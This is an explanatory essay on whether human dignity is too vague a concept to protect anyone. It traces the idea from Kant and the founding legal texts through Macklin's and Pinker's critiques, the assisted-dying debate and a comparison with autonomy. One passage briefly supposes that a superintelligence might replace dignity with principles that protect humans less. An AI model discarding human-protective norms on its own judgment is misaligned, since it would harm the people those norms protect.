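# Is human dignity too vague to protect anyone?

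## What does "human dignity" mean, and what is it supposed to protect?

People who appeal to human dignity mean a worth or standing that every human being has and that forbids treating them in certain ways. The phrase appears in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, in many national constitutions and in codes of medical ethics. People have invoked it against slavery, torture, starvation wages and human cloning, and both sides invoke it in disputes over abortion and assisted dying. In 2003 the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin published an editorial called *Dignity is a useless concept*. Since then a group of critics has held that the phrase is either an empty slogan or a loose name for clearer principles, above all respect for autonomy (a person's capacity and right to make their own decisions). Defenders reply that dignity has definite content, or that even a vague concept can protect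 people.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* entry groups uses of the word under four heads: gravity of bearing; integrity, or living up to one's own or society's standards; elevated rank; and human dignity proper, an unearned worth or status that all humans share equally. Unlike the first three, human dignity does not come in degrees and cannot be lost. Philosophers call it inherent dignity, because a person has it simply by being human, or by being a person. Catholic documents call it ontological dignity. In medicine, the choice between "by being human" and "by being a person" can decide whether an embryo, or a patient in a permanent vegetative state, has any dignity at all.

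### From rank to worth

In classical Rome, *dignitas* was mostly a matter of rank. According to McCrudden's *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights* (2008), a Roman acquired it with public office, and others owed him honour for it; institutions and the state could have it too. This sense lasted a long time. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 refers to "the Crown and royal dignity", and the French revolutionaries of 1789 opened all "dignities", meaning public positions, to every citizen. The American Declaration of Independence does not contain the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, English and French speakers did not regularly use "dignity" for a worth that everyone has until about 1830 to 1850.

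Historians disagree about which earlier writers anticipated the modern idea of dignity. Cicero wrote that sensual pleasure is unworthy of the dignity of the human race, since humans, unlike cattle, can study and reflect. McCrudden takes this as an early sign of the modern idea. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that Cicero was setting a standard for people to live up to, not describing something they may claim from one another. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas defined dignity as the goodness a thing has because of itself, and utility as the goodness it has because of something else. Baertschi (2014), in *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct*, finds the same contrast in Kant five centuries later, except that Aquinas also attributed dignity to angels, God and activities such as contemplation. The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf came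 closer to present usage in 1672, when he described a claim that one person makes on another. He observed that the last resort of someone who is insulted is to answer, "I am not a Dog but a Man as well as yourself".

### Kant on price and dignity

Most later discussion of dignity rests on a distinction Immanuel Kant drew in 1785. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, he divided everything of value into what has a price, and so can be replaced by an equivalent, and what has a dignity, which is above all price and has no equivalent. For Kant, skill and industry have a market price because they serve people's needs, while wit and a lively imagination have what he called an affective price because people enjoy them. Fidelity to promises and benevolence on principle have an inner worth, and nothing in nature or art could make up for their absence.

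In practice, human dignity means that one person's life may not be traded for the lives of others. Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a sixth and giving them his organs. Anyone who thinks of lives as having prices will weigh five lives against one. Kant held that dignity cannot be calculated or compared with a price without assailing its holiness, and most of his readers infer that the surgeon may not kill the sixth patient to save the other five.

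Kant grounded dignity in autonomy, but he meant something narrower than doctors mean by a patient's autonomy. Kantian autonomy is a rational being's capacity to give itself the moral law and live under it. Strictly, dignity belongs only to morality and to humanity so far as it is capable of morality. Kant uses "humanity" as a technical term for the rational power to set and pursue ends, which any rational being would have, whatever its species.

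Kant also stated a command, which philosophers call the humanity formula. It forbids treating any person, yourself included, only as a tool, and requires always also treating them as someone whose own purposes count. The word "only" matters because using someone as a means is not always wrong. A patient uses a surgeon to get well and the surgeon uses the patient to earn a living, but neither wrongs the other, since both have agreed to the arrangement. Kant's example of a wrong is a borrower who promises to repay money and knows that he cannot. The lender could not possibly agree to what the borrower is really doing, so he serves a purpose he has no share in. A researcher who gives patients an experimental drug and tells them it is the standard treatment wrongs them in the same way. Kant thought the formula also required people to further one another's ends as far as they can.

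It is unclear how much of the modern idea comes from Kant. Oliver Sensen, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws on, argues that Kant did not base the duty of respect on any absolute inner value in human beings, and did not use "dignity" to name such a value. This matters less for the later history, because lawyers and bioethicists adopted the popular version of the idea, in which dignity means that nobody may use a human being as a mere instrument.

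### The founding legal texts

Dignity was a political slogan before it was a legal term. The French republicans who abolished slavery in 1848 called it an affront to human dignity, labour movements spoke of the dignity of labour, and from 1891 the Catholic Church built a social doctrine on the idea. Mexico put the word in its constitution in 1917, as did Germany in 1919 and Ireland in 1937, but dignity remained marginal in law until the end of the Second World War.

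The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, opens with the "inherent dignity" of all members of the human family. Its first article begins, "All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights." McCrudden traces how the word got there. John Humphrey, who wrote what was effectively the first draft, did not use it. The French jurist René Cassin added it when he revised the text, and Humphrey continued to think it added only rhetoric. When the South African delegate questioned the term, Eleanor Roosevelt answered that it was there to explain why human beings have rights, but nobody wrote the explanation down. The philosopher Jacques Maritain had advised the negotiators to agree on which practices to forbid, such as torture, and to leave aside why, since Catholics, liberals and communists would never agree on the reasons. McCrudden concludes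 that dignity served as a placeholder where the lack of a theory of human rights would have been embarrassing, and that each party could read its own theory into it.

West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, has the most famous of these clauses. In the translation published by German History in Documents and Images, Article 1 begins: "The dignity of man is inviolable." The next sentence requires every state authority to respect and protect that dignity. The Bundestag, the German parliament, has called the opening sentence the most important in the Basic Law. The drafters argued hard over whether to base it expressly on natural law, a moral order that holds regardless of what laws states enact. In the end they named no philosophical foundation and left the clause open to several.

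Dignity entered medical treaty law in 1997, with the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine of the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation. States that join the convention agree to protect the dignity and identity of human beings and to guarantee everyone respect for their integrity in the application of biology and medicine. The convention does not define dignity. The Council's European Convention on Human Rights, from 1950, does not use the word in its main text. Its drafters listed rights instead, including the right not to be tortured, and people who suspect that the word "dignity" adds nothing can point to that list.

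McCrudden identifies a minimum core of three claims that the texts share: every human being has an intrinsic worth; others must respect that worth, which rules out some kinds of treatment; and the state exists for the sake of the individual, not the other way round. Even this core excludes some views. A believer in racial hierarchy must reject the first claim, and a nationalist who thinks individuals exist to serve the nation must reject the third. Beyond this core, the texts use dignity in different ways. The Universal Declaration ties it to fair pay and social security, while the Geneva Conventions of 1949, on the laws of war, prohibit "outrages upon personal dignity", in particular humiliating and degrading treatment. Guaranteeing decent wages and banning the humiliation of prisoners are both sensible aims, but it is not obvious that both follow from one concept.

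### Ambiguity, vagueness, indeterminacy and redundancy

Critics of dignity tend to run together four complaints that call for different answers.

A word is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings. The dementia-care writers Chris Gastmans and Jan De Lepeleire argued that violation cannot destroy a person's dignity, even in extreme bodily and mental decline, and that loss of dignity therefore cannot be an argument for euthanasia in severe dementia. Baertschi replies that they equivocate between meanings of "dignity". Inherent dignity cannot be lost, but a daughter who says that her father has lost his dignity is probably talking about his self-command and the impression he used to make on others, which a person can lose. The usual remedy for ambiguity is to say which meaning one intends.

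Vagueness is a different problem, because that remedy does not remove it. A word is vague if, even with a single meaning, it has borderline cases where it is unclear whether the word applies. Everyone on a hospital ward might agree that exposing a patient's body to strangers without need violates dignity. By that standard, nurses violate a man's dignity if they leave him uncovered in a public corridor all afternoon, but not if his blanket slips for a second on the way to the X-ray room. The answer changes somewhere between a second and an afternoon, but no one can say at which minute. Nearly every useful word is vague in this way, including "adult", "asleep" and "urgent", and people mostly manage to use them.

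The indeterminacy charge, that dignity is too vague or ambiguous to settle any disputed case, is more serious. Suppose a woman with an incurable disease asks her doctor to help her die. Her supporters say that dignity means deciding for oneself how one's life ends, while her opponents say that it forbids disposing of a human life when it becomes a burden. Both can cite Kant. People most often associate him with respect for individuals as the choosers of their own destiny, which favours the woman. Yet Kant applied the humanity formula to suicide and condemned it, arguing that someone who dies to escape a burdensome condition uses a person merely as a means to keep life bearable up to its end. If Kant's principle supports both answers, a critic may fairly ask what it contributes to the decision.

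The final charge is that dignity is redundant because other principles already cover whatever is sound in appeals to it. Ferdynus (2024), in *Is Dignity Still Necessary in Health Care?*, reports Macklin's examples as the duties to obtain voluntary and informed consent, to protect confidentiality, and to avoid discrimination and abuse. If a doctor discusses a patient's HIV test in a crowded lift, one can call this an offence against the patient's dignity, but "breach of confidence" already identifies the wrong, and the hospital's disciplinary board will need nothing more. The philosopher Michael Rosen tests for redundancy by deleting the word. He asks what would be lost if the first article of the Universal Declaration had "equal in rights" instead of "equal in dignity and rights".

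The last two of these complaints conflict. If "dignity" means the same as "respect for autonomy", it is exactly as determinate, so a critic cannot call it both a synonym and empty in the same use. Vagueness also does not establish indeterminacy. Parties may dispute a case that a vague word clearly covers because one of them would rather not comply.

### Scope, content and strength

Perfect precision is too much to ask of a principle, but a protection has to specify who it covers (its scope), what others may not do to them (its content), and what, if anything, may outweigh it (its strength). If any of these is missing, someone who wants to get around the protection can fill the gap to suit himself, by claiming that this patient does not count, that the rule was not about this procedure, or that this emergency comes first.

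Every medical student learns the rule "no surgery without consent". In its simple form, before particular legal systems add to it, its scope is every patient who is able to decide. Its content is that no surgeon may operate unless the patient has agreed, knowing what the operation involves and what it risks. Its strength is that the patient's own good does not outweigh a refusal, so a man with a gangrenous foot who understands that he may die without an amputation can still say no. The one standard exception is an unconscious patient in an emergency who will die or suffer serious harm if the surgeon waits.

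The rule limits what even well-meaning doctors may do. Suppose a surgeon removing an appendix notices a harmless cyst on the patient's ovary and thinks it would be convenient to take that out too while she is asleep. She has agreed to only one operation, the cyst is not an emergency, and she can decide for herself tomorrow, so the surgeon must leave the cyst alone. Some cases remain borderline, such as a feverish patient who follows half of what the doctor tells her. But the rule makes clear that the doctor has to find out whether she understands enough to choose, and disagreement about her case does not make the case of the man with the gangrenous foot any less clear. A rule passes the test if it settles the clear cases, including those where someone would prefer another answer, and shows what is at issue in the rest.

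The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Dignity* entry lists four features that international lawyers commonly claim for dignity: it is universal, inalienable, unconditional and overriding. The first three concern scope, and together mean that everyone has dignity and nobody loses it through crime, illness or failure. The fourth concerns strength, meaning that dignity takes priority over other considerations. None of the four specifies what dignity consists of, and even its scope is less secure than they suggest. The Universal Declaration's first article describes all human beings as endowed with reason and conscience, which, as Baertschi points out, is strictly false of infants born without most of the brain. The founding texts don't settle whether such a child has dignity because it is human or lacks it because it will never reason.

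So it remains to be seen whether dignity, stated as exactly as its defenders can state it, passes the test that the consent rule passes, and whether it does so without borrowing its content from other principles. A second question concerns superintelligence, an AI that reasons far better than any human in every field, including ethics. If a superintelligence took morality seriously, would an appeal to human dignity bind it, or would it replace dignity with more precise principles that protect humans less?

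## Why do critics call dignity vague, and does the charge hold?

The complaint is older than bioethics. Arthur Schopenhauer, writing about half a century after Kant, thought that Kant's followers had seized on "human dignity" because it sounded like the foundation their ethics lacked. He remarks in *The Essays Of Arthur Schopenhauer* that "the dignity of man" was then the most popular form of Kant's principle in the universities.

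Kant described dignity as an unconditional and incomparable worth. Schopenhauer objected that a thing has worth only for somebody and only in comparison with something else, as when a trader exchanges wheat for barley and a mule. Without that person and that comparison, he argued, the word "worth" has no meaning. "Incomparable worth" would be like "the highest number", a phrase that people can say but cannot think.

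Schopenhauer's objection overlooks another reading of Kant. The claim that a person is above all price can be read as a rule against trading people away, and such a rule does not need a highest number. A mother who says she would not give up her son for any sum is refusing to make that kind of exchange, not naming a very high price, and everyone understands her. But Schopenhauer also complained that people use the phrase "human dignity" where they lack an argument. That complaint does not depend on his theory of worth, and later critics took it up.

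### Macklin's examples

The modern dispute began with Macklin's 2003 editorial in the British Medical Journal, *Dignity is a useless concept*. She asked what the word meant in each of the leading appeals to dignity in medicine.

Macklin started with human rights documents. Few of them deal with medicine. The Council of Europe's convention does, but she found nothing in its use of "dignity" beyond the familiar duties of consent, confidentiality and non-discrimination. She then turned to the American debate about dying in the 1970s. California's Natural Death Act of 1976 invoked patients' dignity and privacy when it allowed adults to instruct their doctors, in writing and in advance, to withhold life-sustaining procedures in a terminal illness. Macklin thought dignity here was simply the patient's right to decide.

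Macklin's next example was medical students practising procedures on the newly dead, which some people say violates the dead person's dignity. The dead can no longer make decisions, so "dignity" cannot mean autonomy here, and she complained that nobody had explained what it did mean. Anyone with a good reason to object, such as the family's wishes, can give that reason without mentioning dignity.

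Macklin's main target was *Human Cloning and Human Dignity*, a 2002 report by the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush. The Council wrote that a child conceived in the ordinary way comes into the world just as its parents did and is therefore their equal in dignity, which suggests that a clone would not be. Macklin objected that the Council gave no criteria for deciding when something violates dignity, and that the concept is "hopelessly vague" without them. As Davis (2008) recounts in *Human Dignity and Respect for Persons*, she contrasted this with a report from the same year by Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which did explain the term. It said that a person's actions and thoughts deserve respect because the person has chosen and organised them from their own point of view. Macklin agreed that this was clear, but said it only described autonomy.

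Macklin concluded that medical ethics could drop the word "dignity" without loss, but that is true only if her translations leave nothing out. Her vagueness argument rests mainly on the cloning report, and there she had a point. Suppose a couple have a son who is a clone of his father. If every human being has inherent dignity, the boy has as much of it as his father, however he was conceived. The Council must have meant something else, perhaps that parents who fix a child's entire genetic make-up treat him as a product made to order. That might be a good argument, but it needs a premise about what parents may choose for their children, which the word "dignity" does not supply.

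People sympathetic to the President's Council on Bioethics admitted that it had not fully explained its appeals to dignity. The bioethicist James Childress told the Council in December 2005 that its report had not established the links between dignity and a ban on cloning, though he thought some of the criticism overstated. Gilbert Meilaender, a Council member, conceded that it may not always have clarified its use of the term as it should have. Still, one report's failure to explain a word is weak evidence that nobody could explain it. A school that forbids bullying without defining it has written a poor rule, but that doesn't show that bullying is an empty idea.

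Mirko Bagaric and James Allan, two legal academics in Australia, made the more general charge in *The Vacuous Concept of Dignity* (2006) that dignity has no boundaries and that judges and scholars invoke it when they have run out of reasons. *Is human dignity the ground of human rights* describes the sceptical position in similar terms. Sceptics say that people can appeal to dignity to support any claim about human rights, and that both sides of the euthanasia debate do so, so the appeal has only rhetorical force.

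The word certainly covers a wide range. The physician Jonathan Mann's classification of dignity violations, as summarised in *A human right to assisted dying*, includes rape, a slap in the face, a doctor who fails to make eye contact, and the experience of applauding at the wrong moment in a concert. *Dignity in the care of older people* reports that Britain's Department of Health, while urging hospital staff to respect dignity, admitted on its website that "There is no clarity about what dignity is".

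But a list like Mann's is mostly evidence of ambiguity. The concertgoer has lost his composure, but nobody has denied his worth as a human being, as a rapist denies his victim's. And no one could use human dignity to defend rape and expect to be understood, so people can't use it to support just any claim.

### Pinker and the colonoscopy

The President's Council answered Macklin in 2008 with *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, a 555-page essay collection. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, attacked it in a New Republic article titled *The Stupidity of Dignity*. He found that the contributors contradicted themselves and one another. They wrote that slavery is wrong because it takes away a person's dignity, but also that nothing anyone does to a person can take it away. They wrote that only some people achieve dignity, through effort and character, but also that everyone, including the lazy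 and the evil, has it in full.

An essay in Public Discourse replied that Daniel Sulmasy, a contributor to the same volume, had already removed the contradictions by distinguishing three senses of the word. Intrinsic dignity is another name for inherent dignity. Attributed dignity is the worth people confer on others or themselves, and it comes in degrees. Dignity as flourishing is the excellence of a life that expresses a person's intrinsic dignity. On this reading, effort and character earn only attributed dignity, and slavery destroys a person's flourishing but not his intrinsic dignity.

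If slavery is wrong only because it stops people flourishing, it is hard to say what is wrong with a master whose slaves thrive. A better explanation is that the master treats someone as property who is not property. A court that convicts an innocent man wrongs him because he is still innocent. Similarly, a master can violate a slave's worth even though he cannot destroy it.

Pinker also argued that dignity is relative, fungible and harmful. It is relative because ideas of dignity vary with time and place. Victorians hiked on sweltering days in starched collars and wool suits. In a story Pinker takes from the economist Thorstein Veblen, a French king roasted to death because he thought it beneath him to move his own throne away from the fire. Dignity is fungible because people exchange it for other goods. They climb out of small cars, let security guards search them and undergo colonoscopies,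 and Pinker concludes that dignity is "a trivial value, well worth trading off for life, health, and safety". It is harmful because despots demand respect through displays of it, and religious authorities have threatened people with death to defend the dignity of their creeds.

The colonoscopy example uses "dignity" in a different sense, to mean composure. A man lying on his side in a gown that is open at the back has given up his composure for an hour, but he has kept his worth as a human being and hasn't agreed that anyone may treat him as if he had none. If prison guards forced the same procedure on him to amuse their colleagues, his posture and exposure would be the same, yet almost everyone would say that the guards violated his dignity and that the hospital did not. "Dignity" in that judgment must mean something other than composure, so patients' willingness to give up composure for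 health doesn't show whether they would give up dignity in this other sense.

Pinker answers that the patient consented and the prisoner did not. He thinks that when people define dignity precisely, it becomes another application of autonomy. That may be right, but it supports the charge that dignity is redundant, not his claim that the value at stake is trivial.

Pinker's examples of relativity have the same weakness. The French king was worried about his rank, which is one of the older meanings of "dignity". But the confusion predates Pinker. Leon Kass, who chaired the President's Council until 2005, often appealed to human dignity against new medical technologies, and he also wrote that licking an ice-cream cone in public is a "catlike activity" that offends people who know better. If a writer objects to cloning and to eating in public in similar terms, a critic may fairly ask whether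 he is defending human worth or good manners.

The charge that dignity is harmful is partly right. Pinker mentions a British schoolteacher in Sudan who faced flogging because her class had named a teddy bear Mohammed. Those who wanted her flogged were defending the dignity of a creed, and human dignity would have been a reason to protect her. His examples of the Taliban's burqas and Maoist China's identical uniforms are stronger. In both, rulers impose on individuals an idea of how a worthy human being should live, and a government could do that in the name of human dignity itself.

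### Both sides of assisted dying

The Council's own staff acknowledged that dignity can support opposite answers. In *Bioethics and the Question of Human Dignity*, the volume's opening chapter, Schulman describes an elderly man with early Alzheimer's disease who considers stopping his heart medicine so that he will die before the dementia becomes severe. One view is that he may, because a quick death from heart disease is more dignified than years of decline. Another is that he may not, because hastening death, even by omission, is incompatible with the equal dignity of all human life. A third is that respecting his dignity means deferring to his decision.

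Assisted dying produces the same pattern. Suppose a man with motor neurone disease will lose the ability to speak and swallow. He understands his situation, nobody is pressuring him, and he asks his doctor for a lethal drug.

If a dying man asks his doctor for a drug to end his life, both sides of the debate can appeal to his dignity. His supporters argue that respecting it means letting him decide how his life ends and allowing others to help him, so the doctor may give him the drug. Their opponents argue that anyone who deliberately ends a life treats it as if it had lost its worth, even at the person's request, so the doctor must refuse. Both sides agree that the man has dignity and that his illness has not reduced it. They disagree about whether a person has authority over his own death, and whether killing someone at his request denies his worth. They would have the same disagreement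 if they replaced "dignity" with "equal worth", and a law ordering doctors to respect the dignity of dying patients would not settle it.

In *Human Dignity in Bioethics and Biolaw* (2001), the legal scholars Deryck Beyleveld and Roger Brownsword called the two positions dignity as empowerment and dignity as constraint. Dignity as empowerment gives a person claims on others and supports his right to make his own choices. Dignity as constraint limits what people may do, including to themselves. If someone in debt wants to sell a kidney, the empowerment view says he may sell it if he chooses freely. On the constraint view, a human body is not something anyone may sell, even with consent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar line between conceptions of dignity that give people rights and those that give them obligations of virtue. In *The Concept of Dignity and Its Use in End-of-Life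 Debates*, Ruth Horn and Angeliki Kerasidou compared debates in England and France and also found two notions, respect for autonomy and respect for humanity.

These labels stop people talking past each other, but they do not end the argument, because each side thinks its own conception captures what human dignity really requires. The constraint view also needs more justification, since it allows others to overrule the person whose dignity they say they are protecting.

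Opponents of assisted dying can make their case without relying on the idea of dignity as a constraint on choice. *Dignity at the End of Life*, a report from the Christian think tank Theos, gives the objection that legalisation might enhance the sense of dignity of a strong-willed minority while putting many more vulnerable people at risk. This claim is largely factual, so experience in places where assisted dying is legal bears on it, whichever conception of dignity is correct.

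Supporters of assisted dying also argue that some deaths are themselves undignified. The bioethicist Søren Holm examines this argument in *Undignified Arguments* (2016). Philosophers had largely driven "dignity" out of English-language bioethics as vacuous. Holm finds it strange that liberal campaigners for assisted dying then brought it back, and that they seemed to assume everyone can recognise an undignified death and that it matters a great deal. He thinks the philosophers were partly wrong, because dignity has a meaning that is lost when they reduce it to other concepts. But he denies that the idea of an undignified death can support the campaigners' argument.

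Holm considers a version of the argument that makes dignity depend on a person's life story. On this view, some ways of dying clash so badly with what was central to a person's life that they are objectively undignified for that person. The man with motor neurone disease might have prided himself all his life on never needing help, and now he cannot feed himself. But suppose the woman in the next bed has the same disease, cannot feed herself either, and wants to go on living. If dependence makes a life undignified, her life is undignified too, which is insulting and hard to believe. If dependence is undignified only for people with values like his, then the judgment depends on his values, and his supporters are back to the argument from choice.

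*Death with dignity* (2002) treats dignity as a matter of living well, which health workers cannot confer on a patient. But they can try to prevent indignities, such as serious pain or the exclusion of patients from decisions about their own deaths. Both sides in the assisted dying debate could accept this. So even where dignity cannot settle whether a doctor may supply a lethal drug, it still rules out leaving a patient in avoidable agony or discussing treatment with the family as though the patient were not in the room.

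### Does disagreement show that a word is empty?

Bagaric and Allan, like other critics, infer from such disputes that dignity has no content. In the 1950s the philosopher W. B. Gallie explained lasting disputes about words differently. He called some concepts, such as art and democracy, "essentially contested", meaning that people keep disputing their proper use with respectable arguments and no single use can be set up as the standard.

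Karklina sets out Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept in *Why human dignity is not an essentially contested concept*. The concept must name something valuable, with several parts that people can rank differently. One person may think free elections matter most to democracy, while another may give more weight to citizens taking part in decisions between elections. The meaning must be open to revision as circumstances change, and people must use the concept knowing that others dispute their use. Gallie added two conditions to distinguish such concepts from mere confusions. The users must trace their idea back to a common original example, and the competition between them must help to develop it.

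Karklina, a legal scholar, thinks dignity seems to meet these conditions, though she is less sure about the last two. She still rejects calling it essentially contested. She argues that if the dispute will eventually end in one correct conception, the concept was never essentially contested, and if it will not, the theory leads to relativism and leaves no hope of a universal standard in human rights law. She would rather start from the minimum core of three claims that McCrudden found in the legal texts.

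Her worry about relativism explains why someone might wish that dignity were not essentially contested, but it doesn't show that dignity isn't. An endless dispute also doesn't make every answer equally good. People may never agree on how democratic Britain's House of Lords is, but they can still agree that a hereditary dictatorship is not a democracy. A stronger objection to calling dignity essentially contested is that Gallie requires such concepts to have a common original example. The oldest model of dignity is the Roman office-holder, whose standing set him above other people, and the modern idea rejects that kind of ranking. If people who argue about human dignity today have a common starting point, it is more likely to be a set of wrongs, such as slavery and the Nazi camps.

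This agreement about wrongs matters more than whether Gallie's label fits. People who disagree about giving the man with motor neurone disease a lethal drug agree that a nurse may not mock him for dribbling. Pinker says one hardly needs "dignity" to explain why it was wrong to gas six million Jews. If he is right, the concept may be redundant in that case, but it can hardly be indeterminate, since nobody doubts what it implies.

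Critics also draw their examples from unusually contested cases. Bioethicists write about cloning and assisted dying because people disagree about them, whereas no journal would publish an article asking whether surgeons may sell photographs of their unconscious patients. Similarly, a lawyer who knew negligence law only from cases that had reached the highest court would think it far less certain than it is in ordinary cases, such as when a surgeon leaves a swab inside a patient. But the agreement about dignity may not extend far. McCrudden himself concluded that beyond the minimum core there is little common understanding of what dignity requires, either within or across jurisdictions.

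### "Autonomy" and "harm" are vague too

Bjørn Hofmann's *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020) reviews the replies to Macklin. He accepts that people use "dignity" vaguely and as a slogan, although he thinks the vagueness has its uses. But people use Macklin's replacements, "autonomy" and "respect for persons", in the same way, so anyone who dismisses dignity as unclear has the same problem with them.

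Davis notes that respect for persons became a principle of research ethics in the United States through the Belmont Report of 1979. The commission that wrote the report counted every human being as a person, but the theologian Joseph Fletcher, writing in the same decade, counted only those who had, among other things, enough intelligence, self-awareness and self-control. The principle therefore protects a severely brain-damaged newborn under the commission's definition but not under Fletcher's. The meaning of "autonomy" has also shifted. Davis argues that in current bioethics it owes less to Kant's self-given moral law than to John Stuart Mill's defense of the freedom to live as one likes without harming others. Kant's version forbids suicide, but under Mill's, other people have no obvious ground to stop a sane adult from committing suicide if the death would harm nobody else.

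"Harm" is no clearer than "dignity" in borderline cases. A man who breaks his neighbour's arm harms him, but it is less obvious that he harms him by opening a better shop across the street or by insulting his religion. If vagueness were reason enough to discard dignity, it would also be reason enough to discard harm and autonomy, and almost nobody wants to do medical ethics without all three. Similarly, Baertschi argues that Macklin's strategy of replacing dignity with other terms works just as well against rights, which Bentham and Marx both wanted to do without.

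The critics' best response is that vagueness comes in degrees. The reply to Pinker in Public Discourse questions whether a choice is still autonomous if the person is brainwashed or on drugs, but it also concedes that "dignity" is more prone to ambiguity than "autonomy". Lawyers have also done more to make autonomy usable. Under English law, a patient can make a decision for himself if he can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate his choice. Two doctors may disagree about a confused patient, but they know what to look for. They would have much less guidance if their hospital told them only to check that an operation was compatible with human dignity.

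That advantage has limits. In the case of the man with motor neurone disease, the four questions establish that he is able to decide, so he may refuse a feeding tube. They do not establish whether his right to refuse treatment extends to a right to a doctor's help in dying. To conclude that it does, someone arguing from autonomy has to add a premise, just as someone arguing from dignity does.

### What is left of the charge

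The indeterminacy charge fails as a claim about every use of the word "dignity", but it holds when someone says that a practice violates human dignity without explaining how. In the dispute over the lethal drug, the scope of the protection is clear, since both sides agree that the man has dignity, and its strength is supposed to be very great. But its content is missing, and each side fills it in from its own convictions.

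This vagueness is dangerous because whoever decides what dignity means can also claim that it overrides everything else. If Kass objected to a life-extending drug by saying that mortality is part of human dignity, a patient who wanted ten more years would have no agreed standard for proving him wrong. The patient could fairly ask why a longer life would deny anyone's worth, and until Kass answered, his appeal to dignity would give the patient no reason to go without the drug.

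Macklin was right to ask the President's Council for criteria. She had not shown that nobody could supply them, although the philosopher Alasdair Cochrane later examined several more precise accounts of dignity and rejected them all. A critic who wants to stop using the word "dignity" also has to argue that other principles already explain everything that is wrong when guards abuse a prisoner for fun.

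## Does dignity add anything to autonomy and respect for persons?

Guards who abuse a prisoner override his wishes, so a critic can explain much of the wrong without mentioning dignity. This is harder when nobody overrides a choice. A woman who will never regain consciousness has no opinion about the jokes her nurses make over her bed, and a man with advanced dementia may laugh along with the people mocking him. If these patients suffer a wrong, it must be something other than the loss of a right to decide.

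### A claim that one case could refute

In general form, the redundancy charge is that whenever an appeal to dignity leads to a sound verdict, autonomy or respect for persons leads to the same verdict. One clear exception would refute it. Macklin could consistently call dignity both redundant and empty because she sorted appeals to it into two groups. Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar who drew on her own cancer treatment in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and the Seriously Ill Patient* (2008), quotes her as calling them "either vague restatements of other, more precise, notions or mere slogans". Macklin found a restatement in the Californian law on dying and a slogan in the cloning report. But her position assumes that nobody ever uses the word with a meaning of its own.

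The theologian Paul Griffiths thinks the vocabularies of autonomy and dignity plainly differ. In *The Very Autonomous Steven Pinker*, published in First Things, he notes that people who argue from autonomy typically support legal abortion, the creation of embryos for their stem cells and medical killing on request, while people who argue from dignity tend to oppose all three. Replacing one word with the other would therefore change policy. A critic can accept this and still call dignity redundant, on the grounds that it adds no sound verdicts and that Griffiths's are mistaken. But if the critic rejects every verdict that dignity adds, no example could count against the claim. A fair test needs cases in which Macklin's supporters would themselves agree that someone has done wrong.

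In the table, dignity means inherent dignity, and autonomy covers a person's present choices and earlier wishes. Respect for persons has its broader Belmont Report meaning, which also includes a duty to protect people who cannot choose. Welfare means how well things go for the person, including pain and distress. Critics of dignity can appeal to welfare too, since they never claimed that autonomy is all that matters in ethics.

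| Case | Autonomy alone | Respect for persons | Welfare | Dignity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student practises inserting a breathing tube in a man who has just died and left no instructions | No clear verdict | Unclear, since he may no longer be a person | Favours the practice, which helps future patients | Unclear; depends on how the student treats the body |
| Nurses mock a permanently unconscious woman who never finds out | Wrong only if she had wishes about it | Wrong, if protection includes protection from contempt | No verdict | Wrong |
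| A nursing home leaves a woman with advanced dementia in wet clothes | Little to go on | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| A doctor humiliates a patient during an examination to which she agreed | Wrong, if she did not agree to the humiliation | Wrong | Wrong, if it distresses her | Wrong |

### The dead and the unconscious

A student who practises inserting a breathing tube on a dead man cannot hurt him, and a future patient may survive because of the practice. If the man had left instructions, they would mostly decide whether the student may do this. He left none, but the hospital can ask his family. Macklin thought reasons like these were all anyone needed, and in this case she seems to be right. A defender of dignity would have to explain how a careful student, working behind a curtain, treats the man as worthless.

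The verdict changes if the staff pose the body for comic photographs. Almost everyone would object without first asking what the family thinks. Yet it is not obvious that dignity explains this objection better than autonomy or respect for persons does. Inherent dignity belongs to human beings, and a corpse may not be one. Defenders of dignity can say that the staff owe respect to the man who died, but critics can equally say that the staff owe respect to the wishes he had while alive.

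Nurses might wash an unconscious woman gently and do every part of the job properly, but joke about her body as they work. She feels nothing, and her relatives never hear of it. Critics of dignity can say that she would have hated the jokes, and that respect for autonomy extends to what people wanted before they lost consciousness. That is a good answer for most adults, but it doesn't cover patients who have never had any wishes about how others treat them.

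Charlie Gard, Alfie Evans and Isaiah Haastrup were infants with devastating brain damage whose cases reached the English High Court in 2017 and 2018. *Dignity as recognition respect* (Ryan, 2026) reports that medical experts testified that the children could not see, hear or respond meaningfully, and were unlikely to be conscious or to feel pain. If a nurse had mocked one of the children to amuse her colleagues, she would have overridden no choice, past or present, and probably caused the child no distress. Most people would still say she had wronged the child.

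The judges also appealed to dignity in deciding whether to continue life support, where the concept added much less. They held that continued treatment was not in the children's best interests and would be an affront to their dignity, and they allowed the hospitals to withdraw it. Ryan observes that on most accounts of dignity it is hard to see why treatment would be an affront, since it did not attack anything that might give the infants their dignity. Ryan still defends the rulings, arguing that the treatment was futile, that nobody could rule out pain, and that no one may impose such a risk, for so little benefit, on a child who cannot consent. A judge could give all these reasons without mentioning dignity. The charge that dignity is redundant therefore looks sound for the decision about life support, although it fails in the case of the nurse who mocks the child.

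### Pinker's appeal to harm

Pinker has an answer to cases like the mocking nurses. In The New Republic, he accepts that degrading people can harden onlookers against them. During China's Cultural Revolution, for example, dissidents were made to wear grotesque haircuts and costumes, which made them easier to despise. But because the dissidents had no choice, he thinks their treatment was already wrong on grounds of autonomy and respect for persons. When nobody is forced, he looks for harm to third parties. He suggests that if people allowed others to desecrate their corpses in public, this might encourage violence against the living. But he says anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom on such grounds must produce evidence, because one can imagine almost anything leading to almost anything else.

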